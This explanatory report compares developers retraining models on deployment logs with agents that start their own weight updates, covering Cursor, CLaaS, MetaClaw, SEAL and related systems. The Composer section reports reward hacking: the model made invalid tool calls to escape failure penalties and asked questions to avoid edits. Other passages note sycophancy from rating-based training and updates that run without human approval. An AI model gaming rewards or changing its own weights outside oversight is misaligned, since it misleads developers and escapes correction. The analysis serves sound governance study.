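# Developer Retraining on Deployment Logs and Agent-Initiated Weight Updates: Where Rules Against Self-Modifying AI Could Draw the Line

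## How a released AI model's weights come to change

AI developers train new versions of their models partly on records of how people used the earlier ones. These records, called deployment logs, can come from a chatbot or a coding assistant and include conversations, transcripts of longer tasks, results returned by software tools, and users' reactions. In developer retraining, the company that makes the model starts a training run on these logs and releases the resulting version. An agent-initiated update is a change to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that the model starts itself while working as an agent, a program that chooses its own next actions and carries them out with tools. So far, agent-initiated updates happen mostly in experiments.

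People who want rules against self-modifying AI often worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each improvement helps produce the next. The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, raises two simpler concerns, that learning after release could give a model an ability it lacked when inspectors examined it, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack, and that it could bring back a bias the developer had trained out. A company's own retraining can also do both, so it is not obvious that a rule should treat the two practices differently.

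### Weights, training and checkpoints

A language model consists of its weights and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Two versions of a model can differ only in their weights.

Training sets the weights. They begin as random numbers, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news site's explainer, recounts, and a training program then adjusts them over a great many rounds. In each round the program runs the model on some examples and computes a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the wanted output. It then works out, for every weight, which way to move it to make the loss smaller. With θ for the whole set of weights, L for the loss and η for a small step size, the simplest form of one round is

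θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where ∇L, the gradient, lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight rises.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a Thinking Machines article on fine-tuning, the leading models have more than a trillion weights and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples, to teach it a task or a manner of answering. It changes the weights by the same mechanism as pretraining. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) distinguishes initial training from later retraining only by purpose and data.

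Fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged and instead train an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes how the model behaves. The usual way to train one is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Where the model has a large table of weights W, LoRA uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin tables that hold far fewer numbers. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. A typical B and A, each 16 numbers wide on its short side, contain about 131,000 between them, less than one per cent as many. Transformer compares an adapter's size to that of a short phone video. Operators can keep many adapters for one base model and swap them at the moment of use, according to AWS's *LoRA*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business. A rule that protected only the original file would not cover a new adapter, which this report counts as a change of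 weights because it changes the numbers that produce the model's answers.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some moment. Engineers can test it, release it, or go back to it later.

### Why a released model normally stays fixed

Using a language model does not train it. The program reads the weights to produce an answer but does not change them, even if the user praises the answer.

Developers have several reasons to keep a released model's weights fixed. New training tends to overwrite what the model knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model that learned from every user would also learn from malicious ones, who could easily teach it to be racist, according to Transformer. Developers also want consistency. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's AI architect Gabe Goodhart links trust in current systems to their fixed weights: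 "If it worked yesterday, it should work today."

The reason most relevant to regulation is loss of certification. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that this limits updates to a model in service more than computing time does. After release, a checkpoint accumulates a benchmark report, a review by testers who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests by customers and sometimes an outside sign-off. These all refer to one specific set of weights, so if the weights change, the documents describe a model that is no longer running.

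Products that seem to remember their users usually do so by keeping notes in a memory file. The software adds the relevant notes to the model's input next time, without changing the weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares the two approaches by giving the retrained model only a question and the original model the question with the relevant fact. Notes can also improve a model's performance considerably. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) raised a fixed model's success on simulated banking tasks to 1.6 times the baseline by telling it only whether each attempt had succeeded. They work for a company that makes such a memory system.

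The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, complains that AI companies throw away their most valuable data, the experience that models gather at work. Online learning would use this data to update a model repeatedly. As of December 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote, no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, though the coding company Cursor was already updating a narrower model several times a day.

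### One update, step by step

Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide for engineers who run machine-learning systems, divides a model update into stages, from extracting the data to monitoring the new model, and describes how either people or an automatic pipeline can carry them out. It mainly covers predictive software, such as systems that estimate which customers will leave, and does not discuss the model doing this work itself. A language model agent with the right access could carry out nearly every stage.

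| Step | A person | A fixed program | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record use | An employee saves a session by hand | The product stores every session | The agent saves transcripts of its own work |
| Select examples | Staff read sessions and pick some | A filter keeps sessions that meet set conditions | The agent searches the logs and picks |
| Grade them | Reviewers or users score the answers | Software runs the code and notes pass or fail | The model scores answers, its own included |
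| Start the run | An engineer enters the command | A timer or a threshold sets it off | The agent calls the training service |
| Train | Staff choose the settings | The training program computes the new weights | The agent chooses the settings |
| Test | Evaluators try out the new checkpoint | A test suite compares old and new scores | The agent runs tests, or writes them |
| Approve | A responsible employee signs off | The pipeline accepts any checkpoint above a set score | The agent decides to keep the new weights |
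| Release | An engineer switches the service over | The pipeline switches it over | The agent loads the new weights in place of the old |
| Restore the old version | An engineer reloads the earlier checkpoint | An alarm reloads it when errors rise | The agent reloads it |

Training differs from the other rows because a program does the arithmetic whoever is in charge, since nobody picks a trillion numbers by hand. In one exception, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model of 27 billion weights diagnose its failures, write changes into its own weights without any training run, test them and decide whether to submit them.

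The event or decision that starts a training run is its trigger. Google Cloud lists five triggers: a manual request, a schedule, the arrival of new data, a drop in the model's performance, and a marked shift in the data the model receives. Only a manual request needs somebody to act at the time. The other four start a run when a condition that an engineer set earlier is met. In Google Cloud's *Build a pipeline for continuous model training*, for example, new entries in a database start the training. The pipeline then files the new model in a registry, evaluates it and sends an email, so a person who relied on that email would learn of the run after the model existed.

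Testing and approval are separate steps, though they are easily confused. A test measures performance, for instance that the new checkpoint solves 71 per cent of a set of programming problems where the old one solved 68. Approval is the decision to replace the weights in use with the new ones. In a fully automatic pipeline, that decision is only a comparison with a threshold, and the last human judgement was the choice of that threshold.

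Developers can restore an old version of a model only if they kept it. For each pipeline run, Google Cloud recommends recording a pointer to the previous model so that it can be restored. It also recommends recording the settings, the test results and the "executor", meaning whoever or whatever ran the pipeline. If the update was an adapter, restoring the old version can be as simple as removing a small file. Restoring the old weights does not undo anything the new model did while it was in service.

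### Two pure cases and 1,000 sessions

In pure developer retraining, staff perform or order every step. Software does most of the work, but for each update a person decides which logs to use, when to start the run and whether to release the result. In a purely agent-initiated update, the agent selects the examples, starts the run and installs the new weights without anyone else making a decision along the way. Many arrangements fall between these two, such as an agent that prepares a run and waits for an engineer to approve it.

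Suppose a company operates a coding assistant, and its logs hold 1,000 sessions from the past month in which the user accepted the assistant's code and the code then passed its tests. An engineer finds those sessions, chooses to train a LoRA adapter on them with two passes in a fixed order, and starts the run. The new adapter does well on the company's test suite, so the engineer deploys it.

Now suppose that the engineer is on holiday. The assistant can reach the logs and the training service through its tools. It runs the same search, submits the same settings, starts the run, checks the same test suite and loads the adapter. The training program works the same way on both occasions:

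θ₁ = T(θ₀, D, c)

Here θ₀ is the starting checkpoint, D is the 1,000 sessions in order, c is the settings (including the random seed), T is the training algorithm, and θ₁ is the resulting weights, including the adapter. The formula has no term for who gave the command, so the same inputs produce the same weights whether the engineer or the assistant starts the training.

Repeating a training run with the same settings may not produce exactly the same weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which a chip adds a long list of numbers can change the last digits of the sum. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the machine adds 0.1 and 0.2 first, and 0.6 if it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first. Graphics chips split sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and the order can vary from run to run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break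 on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs that used the same base model, seed and division of work among chips but still did not match bit for bit.

Engineers can remove this scatter, though with trade-offs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that careful settings make training repeatable on one platform and software release, but generally not across different hardware. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) names DeepSeek-V4 as a frontier model whose training system is deterministic from end to end. *OPEN-1B* (2026) sets a stricter standard, identical bits on different kinds of chip, so that outsiders can audit any step of a pretraining run. The scatter hardly matters for the coding assistant, because it comes from the hardware and would also appear if an engineer ran the job twice, so it doesn't show who started the job.

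An inspector who had only the data, the algorithm and the finished weights could not tell an engineer's update from the assistant's. An agent would probably not choose the same 1,000 sessions as an engineer. Perhaps it would favour tasks on which it already scores well, and the weights would then differ. But a second engineer with other priorities would also choose differently, so an unusual selection is weak evidence of who made it. To tell the updates apart, the inspector would need the history of the run, including who searched the logs, who called the training service and who switched the service over to the new weights.

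### Which step a rule could look at

A rule against self-modifying AI therefore has to specify which step it covers, and there are three main candidates. The first is starting the run and approving the result. A rule that covered this step would allow the engineer's update and forbid the assistant's, although the two adapters are the same. This is close to the everyday meaning of "self-modifying", but it leaves unclear how to treat updates triggered by a timer or a performance threshold, since neither a person nor the model acts at that point.

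The rule could instead depend on the source of the examples, so that any training on records of the model's own use counts as self-modification. It would then cover both updates, along with a great deal of ordinary product development. Or the rule could ignore who or what started the update and where the examples came from, and depend on testing how large the change is and what the model can or will do that it couldn't or wouldn't before. The rule would then allow both updates or prohibit both, and an agent could lawfully retrain itself as long as the change stayed small and harmless.

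## How developers retrain on user conversations and agent transcripts

Developers already routinely retrain models on user conversations. According to Engadget's September 2026 guide, *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok all train on consumer conversations unless the user opts out. Before a conversation can affect a model's weights, the company needs permission to use it, software strips out personal details, and people or programs turn what remains into a training signal.

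### Which conversations a company may use

Before August 2025, Anthropic trained its Claude models on a consumer's chats only if that person had opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) changed this. The company asked everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether it could train future models on their chats and coding sessions, and existing users had to answer by 8 October to keep using Claude. Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) classes it as opt-out, because Anthropic may use the data unless the person disables the setting.

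Anthropic has revised its privacy policy several times since then and kept this arrangement. The July 2026 version added details about the data involved when Claude carries out multi-step tasks or works with connected apps, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic privacy policy*, an automated tracker page, records a further version dated 10 September 2026, whose main changes concern users in Korea.

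According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the permission covers the whole conversation and data from Claude for Chrome, which works inside a web browser. It excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies that content into the conversation. If users later withdraw permission, Anthropic leaves their stored chats out of future training runs, but the chats remain in runs that have begun and in finished models, as Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting?* explains.

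Other large developers also switch training on by default. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* applies this to ChatGPT and to the coding agent Codex, which has a separate control for training on the full environment the agent works in. Google long tied training to chat history, so anyone who refused the first lost the second. In November 2026, Google's *We’re updating controls in the Gemini app* announced separate settings, though users still have to find the training one and turn it off, according to UA.News' *Google separates Gemini chat history and AI training settings*. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) describes a similar setting for the company's personal agent. The retention periods below also draw on Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Business Today's *Can people at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft read your AI chats?*

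| Product | How a user refuses training | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | At sign-up, or later in the privacy settings | Five years if the user allows training, 30 days otherwise |
| ChatGPT and Codex | In the data controls or the privacy portal | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them, with legal and security exceptions |
| Gemini | In the new training setting | 18 months by default, about two months with history off, up to three years if a human reviewer has read them |
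| Muse (UK) | In the data controls | Users can delete all their Muse data by resetting the agent |

These arrangements mostly exclude business customers. Anthropic's consumer terms do not apply to its plans for companies, governments and schools, or to its API, the interface through which other firms' software uses the model. OpenAI excludes business plans and its API by default, though those customers can opt in. Google may apply different terms to work and school accounts. On 24 April 2026, GitHub began training on individual subscribers' sessions with its Copilot programming assistant unless they had opted out, but it excluded its business plans.

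Users cannot always keep their chats out of training data, even by opting out. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic may train its misuse-detection models on chats that its safety systems flag. Engadget found that Meta gives US users no way to refuse training on their Meta AI chats, while people in the EU and the UK can object through a form.

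### Why consent does not settle the question of self-modification

These rules exist to protect privacy. Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* (2025) describes how Stanford researchers compared 28 policy documents from six American AI companies, using a method based on California's consumer privacy law. The researchers objected to long data retention, training on children's data and unclear documents, and they recommended a federal privacy law. These are all concerns about how companies handle personal information. A rule against self-modification would instead govern how a model changes, so a company can satisfy either kind of rule while breaking the other.

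If 200 of the coding assistant's 1,000 logged sessions came from users who had refused to let their data be used for training, the privacy terms would require the company to leave those sessions out. The engineer could then train the assistant on the remaining 800, or the assistant could train itself on them if it had access to the training service. If every user refused, the company could pay programmers to write examples, or an agent could train on problems it had made up, and no user's privacy would be at stake. A privacy breach can also happen without any change to the weights, for instance when an employee reads a user's chat.

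Privacy duties can make it harder for an inspector to reconstruct an update. A company that deletes chats after 30 days, or cuts the link between a chat and its author, may be unable to show later exactly which sessions went into a run. But a company must track which sessions may enter which run to honour users' refusals, and an inspector could use those records.

### Removing personal details

The simplest protection is to detach a chat from the account it came from. Anthropic does this automatically before using the data, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, and then filters or obscures sensitive details in the text. Meta removes names, email addresses and phone numbers from Muse sessions and excludes interactions that contain private messages.

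Finding such details takes a separate model because names and private dates often lack a recognisable format like that of a phone number. OpenAI has published its model for this task, Privacy Filter, and uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work. Privacy Filter is a small model, with 1.5 billion weights. It reads a text in a single pass and labels each token as ordinary text or as part of one of eight kinds of private detail, including names, addresses, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. Software then replaces each detail labelled as private with a placeholder. In OpenAI's example, an email from Maya Chen to Jordan, the same placeholder replaces both names, and the filter also masks the date of a product launch.

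On a standard benchmark, the filter found 98.04 per cent of the personal details, and 94.04 per cent of what it masked was personal. At the scale of a popular chatbot, missing about two details in every hundred would leave many in the training data. OpenAI warns that the filter does not make data anonymous, and the surrounding text can still identify someone after the names are removed.

Masking personal details such as names usually leaves the useful part of a coding agent's records intact, because developers can still see whether the programmer kept an edit.

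### Turning logs into training signals

A cleaned log records what happened, but training also needs a signal for which outputs to make more likely. Developers can extract that signal in three main ways.

A demonstration is an answer for the model to imitate. Google's human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, judge whether the responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Training can then use the reviewer's version as the target output. The loss for each token is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the reviewer's token. If training raises P from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.69.

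A preference pair consists of two answers to the same request and a judgement of which is better. A log can supply one when a user asks for a second attempt and keeps it. Developers commonly use such pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score r. It treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of which answer people will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

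If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. The reward model can then grade answers that no person has seen.

The third kind of signal is a reward, a number attached directly to something the model did. A coding agent can receive 1 if its code passes the tests and 0 if it fails. User ratings can also serve as rewards, although they favor whatever pleases people, as OpenAI learned in 2025 when an update made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. Agent transcripts suit this method well because they often record both the attempt and its outcome. *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, dataleverage's commentary on the companies' terms, rates data from coding agents as far more valuable than other records of AI use.

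### Cursor Tab: rewards from accepted suggestions

Cursor makes a code editor, and its Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) wrote in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (reinforcement learning, or training on rewards) that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. This gives Cursor plenty of data on which suggestions programmers accept.

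Cursor wanted the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance was at least 25 per cent. Jain illustrates this with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when the model shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is above zero exactly when p exceeds 0.25.

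Suppose the model makes 100 suggestions in situations where programmers accept 40 per cent of them, and another 100 where they accept 10 per cent. The first hundred earn 40 × 0.75 − 60 × 0.25 = 15, and the second hundred earn 10 × 0.75 − 90 × 0.25 = −15, for a total of zero. A model that makes no suggestions in the second situation earns 15 overall, and its acceptance rate rises from 25 to 40 per cent, but programmers lose ten suggestions they would have accepted. Cursor's engineers made a judgement about the product when they chose these rewards, because the rewards determine how many good suggestions the model gives up to avoid bad ones. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, the model would need an even chance of acceptance before making a suggestion. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also takes account of the suggestion's length.

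The training program applies the rewards by a method called policy gradient. For one action it makes the adjustment

θ_new = θ_old + η R ∇ log π(a | s, θ_old)

where s is the state of the code, a is what the model did, π is the probability the model gave to doing it, and R is the reward. In practice the program averages over a large number of actions. A positive reward makes the action more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely. Showing nothing earns zero and so has no direct effect. The model learns to stay silent because each rejection lowers the probability of a suggestion, and some of that probability passes to the option of showing nothing.

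The method is only valid for actions produced by the weights currently being trained. Each update makes the old data out of date, so Cursor has to release the new checkpoint to users and collect their reactions before it can update the model again. As of September 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours. According to Jain, most developers instead trained on fixed datasets or used paid labellers, and released a new model every few months.

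The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If the 28 per cent is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

Cursor chose to build the judgement about which suggestions to show into Tab's own weights, but it could have used a separate model instead. In 2022 the researcher Parth Thakkar found that GitHub's Copilot used a small separate model to score each suggestion on 11 features, and hid those that scored below 15 per cent.

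An open-source imitation of the Cursor loop shows how rough such signals can be. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the editor reports a rejection unless the user presses Tab within ten seconds, before doing anything else. The training program therefore counts a suggestion as rejected even if the programmer only looked away to answer the phone.

### Composer: a new checkpoint every five hours

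Cursor's Composer models do longer tasks, in which they read files, run commands and edit code across a project. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended the Tab method to these models. Both Composer 2 and its successor start from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*.

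Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments. These can reproduce the computer fairly well, but users are much harder to simulate, so Cursor turned to live sessions. In each cycle, software collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and converts the users' reactions into rewards. The training program then adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check for significant drops in performance, and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in one day.

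Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. The agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delay fell by 10.3 per cent. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The first two measures also resemble the user reactions that the training rewards, so they are better evidence that the training produced more of those reactions than that the code improved by an independent standard.

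Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better reward without doing what the developer wanted. The first involved tool calls, the commands by which an agent reads a file or runs a program. Cursor originally discarded any session with an invalid tool call, so Composer avoided the penalty for failing a task if it made one. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those sessions and counting them as negative examples.

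In the other case, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing fell steeply. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor had deliberately built the option of doing nothing into Tab's reward, but for Composer it became a loophole. Staff noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

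Cursor argues that live training makes such tricks harder to get away with, because real users complain when the work isn't done. This is plausible for broken tool calls but less convincing for the questions, since a user may welcome a question and cannot see that the model has begun to ask everyone. Cursor found that problem in its own charts, and only after the altered behaviour had reached users.

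In the tool-call case, Composer had no control over the training service and did not start any run. Yet its behaviour determined which of its sessions became training examples, and so influenced its next weights. This would count as ordinary developer retraining under a rule against self-modification that depended only on who started the update.

### What staff still do

Software carries out most of the steps in Cursor's loop, from recording users' reactions to computing the new weights. The loop processes billions of tokens in five hours, more than any engineer could read or grade in that time.

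Staff work mostly on the loop itself. They decide what earns a reward and how much, choose the tests a checkpoint must pass, watch for odd behaviour after deployment, and fix the reward when they find any. These decisions affect every later update, although staff may make them days or weeks before a given run starts. Jackson and colleagues are less clear about how a checkpoint is approved. They write that "we deploy the checkpoint" if the results are good, which could mean that an engineer reads the test results each time or that a program compares them with a threshold. A five-hour cycle may also give an engineer too little time for a real review.

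Google's human reviewers stay closer to the data, because they read conversations one at a time.

Cursor expects its agents to work for longer stretches, with users checking in every few hours or less often. Each session would then yield fewer user reactions, but each would apply to a finished piece of work. The company is also exploring versions of Composer for individual organisations, trained on how their programmers work. If each customer had its own weights, Cursor's staff would have many more checkpoints to test and approve.

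## Systems that start their own fine-tuning

Researchers and independent developers have built agents whose weights change during use without an engineer starting each training run. In most of these systems, a counter or a clock starts the run rather than the model, which only supplies the examples. The model's role is smallest in CLaaS, where it just does its ordinary work, and largest in Symbio, where it can start a training run during a conversation.

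### CLaaS: training whenever enough examples arrive

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes continual learning as a service. A developer connects an existing agent by changing one line of code so that the agent's requests go to the CLaaS server. The server answers them and stores each exchange in a buffer, together with a reward from an automatic check of the response. Once the buffer holds a minimum number of examples, a training process running alongside the server draws a random batch, adjusts a LoRA adapter and loads the new adapter into the server. This repeats for as long as examples keep arriving.

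The loop resembles Cursor's, except that CLaaS does not need fresh data after every update. It reuses an example for dozens of updates and corrects for its age. For each token in a stored response, the training program computes

ρ = π_now / π_then

where π_then is the probability that the model gave the token when it wrote it, and π_now is the probability under the current weights. The program caps the effect of this ratio. With a cap of 1.2, a rewarded token stops pushing the weights once training has made it 1.2 times as likely as it was originally.

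Cursor also tests each checkpoint before release, whereas Fallah and colleagues describe no test or approval between training and loading. In their system, a person decides to install the service and sets the minimum number of examples. After that, no one decides on individual updates, though the operator can presumably shut down the training process.

Fallah and colleagues tested the system on Qwen3-8B, a small open model with eight billion weights. Its instructions contained several complicated rules, and a second model tried to make it break them, changing tactics as Qwen3-8B improved. Without training, Qwen3-8B followed the rules in 27.2 per cent of cases. Training on 100 scenarios with the best of three methods raised this to 75.2 per cent. Putting earlier examples into the model's input, without changing the weights, gave only 24.1 per cent. The trained model also lost less of what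 it had learned on earlier scenarios, 4.2 percentage points against 8.9.

These figures are averages over nine runs, but they cover only one task and one small model. The other two training methods reached only 43.9 and 49.0 per cent, and training with one of them became unstable when the program kept examples for too long. If a live service loaded every update untested, users would be the first to encounter such a failure.

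### MetaClaw: training while the user is away

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made the user's absence part of the trigger for fine-tuning. The system sits between OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people use through messaging apps, and the language model that runs it. When the agent fails at tasks, another language model reads the transcripts and writes short instructions, called skills, for example to make a backup before changing a file. MetaClaw immediately adds these skills to the input of the agent's model. More slowly, a cloud service trains a LoRA adapter on the agent's conversations, using rewards from a model that scores the agent's responses.

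A scheduler starts this training when two conditions hold. The software must have collected enough scored examples, and the user must appear to be away. Any of three signs will do for the second condition:

- The time falls within the user's sleeping hours, for example 23:00 to 07:00.
- Nobody has touched the keyboard or mouse for 30 minutes.
- The user's Google Calendar shows a meeting.

If the user comes back during a run, the training program saves its progress and continues in the next idle period. Xia and colleagues chose this arrangement for convenience, since the agent stops working while the software swaps in new weights. The pause lasts several minutes, according to the software's guide, aiming-lab's *MetaClaw* (2026). This schedule has the side effect of changing the weights when the user is least likely to notice.

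The two kinds of learning can interfere with each other. Suppose the agent fails a task by overwriting a file without a backup, and the software then adds a skill about backups. Training on the old failure would adjust the weights to fix a mistake that the skill has already corrected. MetaClaw therefore discards the stored examples whenever its set of skills changes, and trains only on what the agent does afterwards.

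Xia and colleagues tested MetaClaw on 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays. In the first 30 days, the open model Kimi-K2.5 scored 21.4 per cent without help, 28.3 with skills, and 40.6 with skills and weight training. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, scored 41.1 without help. Weight training helped most on tasks that required a completely correct file. Kimi-K2.5 completed 2.0 per cent of these with or without skills and 16.5 per cent after weight training, though its multiple-choice answers became slightly worse.

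Xia and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves, so, as they acknowledge, real users may not see gains of the same size. Kimi-K2.5 may also have come close to GPT-5.2 partly by learning from it. By default, the software uses GPT-5.2 both to score the responses and to write the skills, and the experiment may have used those settings.

The user can prevent an update in several ways. Weight training is off until the user enables it during setup, calendar access needs a separate setting, and a single command stops the whole program. But once weight training is on, the software installs each new adapter without further approval. A law based on who starts an update would have to specify whether this standing permission counts as the user starting it.

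The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings* compares MetaClaw with OpenClaw-RL, a related Princeton project that feeds users' replies and test results directly into training as they arrive.

### SEAL: the model writes its own training examples

In CLaaS and MetaClaw, the model produces training examples as a by-product of its work. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, an MIT system in which the model writes them deliberately. SEAL is built around the self-edit, a text in which the model specifies the data, and sometimes the training settings, for an update to its own weights.

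When the material is a passage of facts, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The researchers give the model a passage and ask it to list implications of the content. The resulting list is the self-edit, SE.
2. The training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on it: θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, or training by imitation.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
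4. The program compares the scores of five such copies, each trained on a different self-edit, and keeps the self-edit that led to the best score.
5. After 50 passages, the program fine-tunes the original model to write more self-edits like the ones it kept.

Steps 2 and 3 form an inner loop that tests updates on copies of the model, which are not used again. Step 5 belongs to an outer reinforcement-learning loop, whose lasting result is a model that writes better training material. In general, the reward is 1 if a self-edit improves the copy's performance and 0 otherwise. Self-edits with a reward of 0 contribute nothing to the calculation, so the outer loop amounts to training the model to imitate the successful ones.

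Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of this on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, and then tested it on new passages. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage in view. The left column shows results when the model learned one passage at a time, and the right column shows results when it learned 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
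|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| With the model's own implications, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| With implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| With the model's own implications, after the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the raw passage achieved almost nothing, so the rewriting matters a great deal. It is less clear that the model being trained has to do it. With single passages, SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1's material is 0.7 points, or about seven of the 974 questions, which could easily be chance. With 200 passages, the lead is 4.4 points. Both are still good results for a model much smaller than GPT-4.1.

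A second experiment used puzzles from ARC, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In each self-edit, the model chose whether to add rotated, flipped or resized versions of the examples, how large the training steps should be, how many passes to make, and which tokens to count in the loss. Zweiger and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, with 11 puzzles for the outer loop and eight for the test. The model wrote five self-edits for each test puzzle, and 29 of the 40 (72.5 per cent) led to a correct answer, compared with 20 per cent before the outer loop. Without any fine-tuning, the model solved none of the puzzles. With settings that researchers had worked out by hand, it solved all eight, but Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that were solvable in this way. The experiment shows that a model can learn to choose sensible training settings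 from a short list, but not that it can choose better than an expert.

When Zweiger and colleagues updated the SEAL model on a series of passages, one at a time, its accuracy on earlier passages also gradually declined, although it never collapsed. They had not trained the model to retain earlier material, and they suggest penalising such losses in the reward. The method requires a lot of computation too. Each trial of a self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, and one round of 750 trials took about six hours on two high-end graphics chips.

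In SEAL, the model writes its own fine-tuning data, but the researchers start the runs, supply the passages and provide the questions that determine the reward. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, whereas SEAL limits it to data and settings that a fixed procedure then applies.

Zweiger and colleagues also imagine a model that learns when to update its weights and does so partway through its reasoning or after a conversation. They suggest that the model, which would already write its own training material, could also write its test questions, so people would not have to supply them. Zweiger told MIT News in November 2025 that fully deployed self-adapting models were "still far off".

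### Instruction-Level Weight Shaping: edits that build up to a training run

Rimom Costa, a support engineer at Adobe, designed a system in which the model's proposals also affect when training happens. The system, described in *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (Costa, 2025), changes the agent's written instructions first and its weights only later. After each support session, a language model reads the transcript and the user's one-to-five-star rating, then proposes edits to the instructions, the stored user preferences or the agent's tools.

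In one session, the model attributed the high memory use of php-fpm, a program that serves web visitors, to scheduled background jobs. Costa pointed out that background jobs run in a different program. The system added this as a rule, and in a new session on the same problem, the model's first answer gave the correct cause, a high volume of web requests.

Each edit takes effect immediately. An automatic gate then compares the average rating over a set number of sessions before and after the edit. It keeps the edit if the average has risen by at least 0.05 stars and a statistical test gives a p-value of 0.05 or less, meaning that a useless edit would produce so large a rise at most one time in 20. If the edit fails, the model may repair it once. After a second failure, the software restores the old instructions. Administrators can veto an accepted edit during a review period, and the software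 includes their vetoes in the model's later input so that the model doesn't keep proposing the same edit.

The software adds up the length of the accepted edits. When the total passes a limit, it builds a training set from rated answers and fine-tunes the model offline. Each answer counts according to its rating r:

w = (r − 1) / 4

A five-star answer therefore counts fully, a three-star answer counts half, and a one-star answer does not count. As in CLaaS, retraining starts when a counter reaches a limit, but this counter increases only when the gate accepts an edit the model proposed. A model that wrote longer edits would reach the limit sooner. Vetoing an edit subtracts it from the total. The new weights get less scrutiny than the edits did, because Costa's algorithm deploys the retrained model right after training, without a second round of ratings.

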